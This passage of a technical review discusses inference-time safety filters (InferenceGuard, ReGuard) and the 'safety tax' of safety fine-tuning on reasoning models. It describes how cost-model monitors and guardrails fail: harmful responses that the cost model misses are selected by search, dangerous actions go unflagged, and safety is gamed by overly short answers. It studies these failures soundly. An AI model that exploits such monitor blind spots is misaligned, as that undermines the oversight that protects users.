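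The critic learns from five responses that the unmodified language model wrote to each training prompt. It therefore estimates what that model would do next, much like $B^{\pi}$, rather than whether a safe continuation exists, as $B^*$ would. It also accepts a partial response if it estimates a chance above one half of staying within the budget, which is a much looser standard than that of $B^*$.

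On a standard set of test prompts, 91.04 per cent of the responses from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all responses did, and they were also more useful than those from any other method compared. Methods that added a weighted safety cost to the objective sometimes had a reasonable average cost, but all exceeded the budget on some responses. Another method, ARGS, stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for usefulness.

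The 91.04 per cent is consistent with the theorem, which describes an exact optimal policy under an infinite penalty, because InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. If the language model rarely produces a safe answer to a prompt, the search may not find one. The 100 per cent does not prove that failures never occur, because safe responses to all 3,400 test prompts would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 0.09 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

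A more basic limitation is that "safe" here means a total of at most 10 from the cost model. Call a response flagged if its total is higher. Then

$$\mathbb P(\text{harm})=\mathbb P(\text{harm, flagged})+\mathbb P(\text{harm, not flagged}).$$

The theorem makes the first term zero but doesn't affect the second, which depends entirely on the cost model. The reported safety rates don't measure the second term, because the same cost model defines the constraint and grades the responses.

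Searching can increase the second term. Suppose each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being a harmful response that the cost model misses. Then 100 independent candidates have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such response, and the search will choose it if it scores highest for usefulness. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

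### Guardrails trained on outcomes

Observing consequences instead of judging text can give a better damage signal. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) do this for language model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They count it as a failure when a car crashes or a shopping cart exceeds its budget, whatever the model wrote. They also argue that refusing to act is not always safe, since a car heading for an obstacle still needs steering.

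Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that works as a safety filter. It estimates from a text description whether an action will lead to failure, and supplies a replacement if so. They trained it in simulation with the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues. In a driving task, they compared it with a guardrail that could read the car's exact position and heading:

| Guardrail in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
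|---|---|---|
| With the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, with text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |

General-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, prompted to do the same job without special training, failed in 59 to 77 per cent of runs.

ReGuard mostly erred by missing dangerous actions. It correctly passed 99 per cent of the actions from which its own replacement policy could recover, but flagged only 56 per cent of those from which the policy could not. ReGuard is therefore far from the perfect filter that the separation theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes.

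Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor that predicts only whether the next step will cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely helped, because a crash was often already unavoidable when the monitor predicted one. In the two-route example, such a monitor would flag "fast" and D's action but miss "shortcut", as the first round of the barrier iteration does.

The results do support learning safety separately in one respect. Without retraining, the same guardrail improved the success rates of three driving agents built on language models of different sizes.

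Once a language model acts on the world, its transitions are no longer fully known. In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent for an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent for one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The approach also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is still an open problem for many tasks. Harm from a paragraph of medical advice is much harder to observe than a collision in a simulator.

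### Whether adding safety costs performance

Developers usually make language models safer by changing their weights through further training, and this can reduce their abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect on models trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples from either of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions:

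| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy fell below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but almost a third of the answers were still harmful.

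The trade-off between accuracy and safety varied across two other models. For one, SafeChain reduced accuracy on the science benchmark by 1 point, while harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. For the other, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers did not fall. The main comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from further training of any kind.

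The harm figures again come from a learned judge, a moderation model that graded answers to 1,000 prompts. One example that Huang and colleagues present as a clear violation is an answer to a question about the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Another judge might well have accepted that answer.

Later work suggests that the loss depends on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce it, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, and aims to reduce it to zero by rewarding the model for behaviour that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a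 slight loss.

These results are consistent with separating safety from performance. A requirement to refuse harmful questions does not rule out any correct answer to a mathematics problem, so the best safe policy would score as well on these benchmarks as the best policy without the requirement. The lost accuracy must come from how the developers trained the model. In a sequential pipeline, the same weights store both the reasoning and the refusals, and training for one can damage the other. The separation theorem concerns a filter outside the task policy, which does not change the policy's weights. Oh and colleagues likewise describe the safety tax as a finding about specific fine-tuning pipelines.

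The safety tax is still a practical reason to keep the two apart. InferenceGuard and ReGuard leave the original model's weights unchanged, so they cannot damage its reasoning in this way. They can still reduce performance by blocking good answers, and InferenceGuard's search adds computing time to every response. One could test this directly by putting such a filter around s1.1-32B and measuring both columns of the table again.
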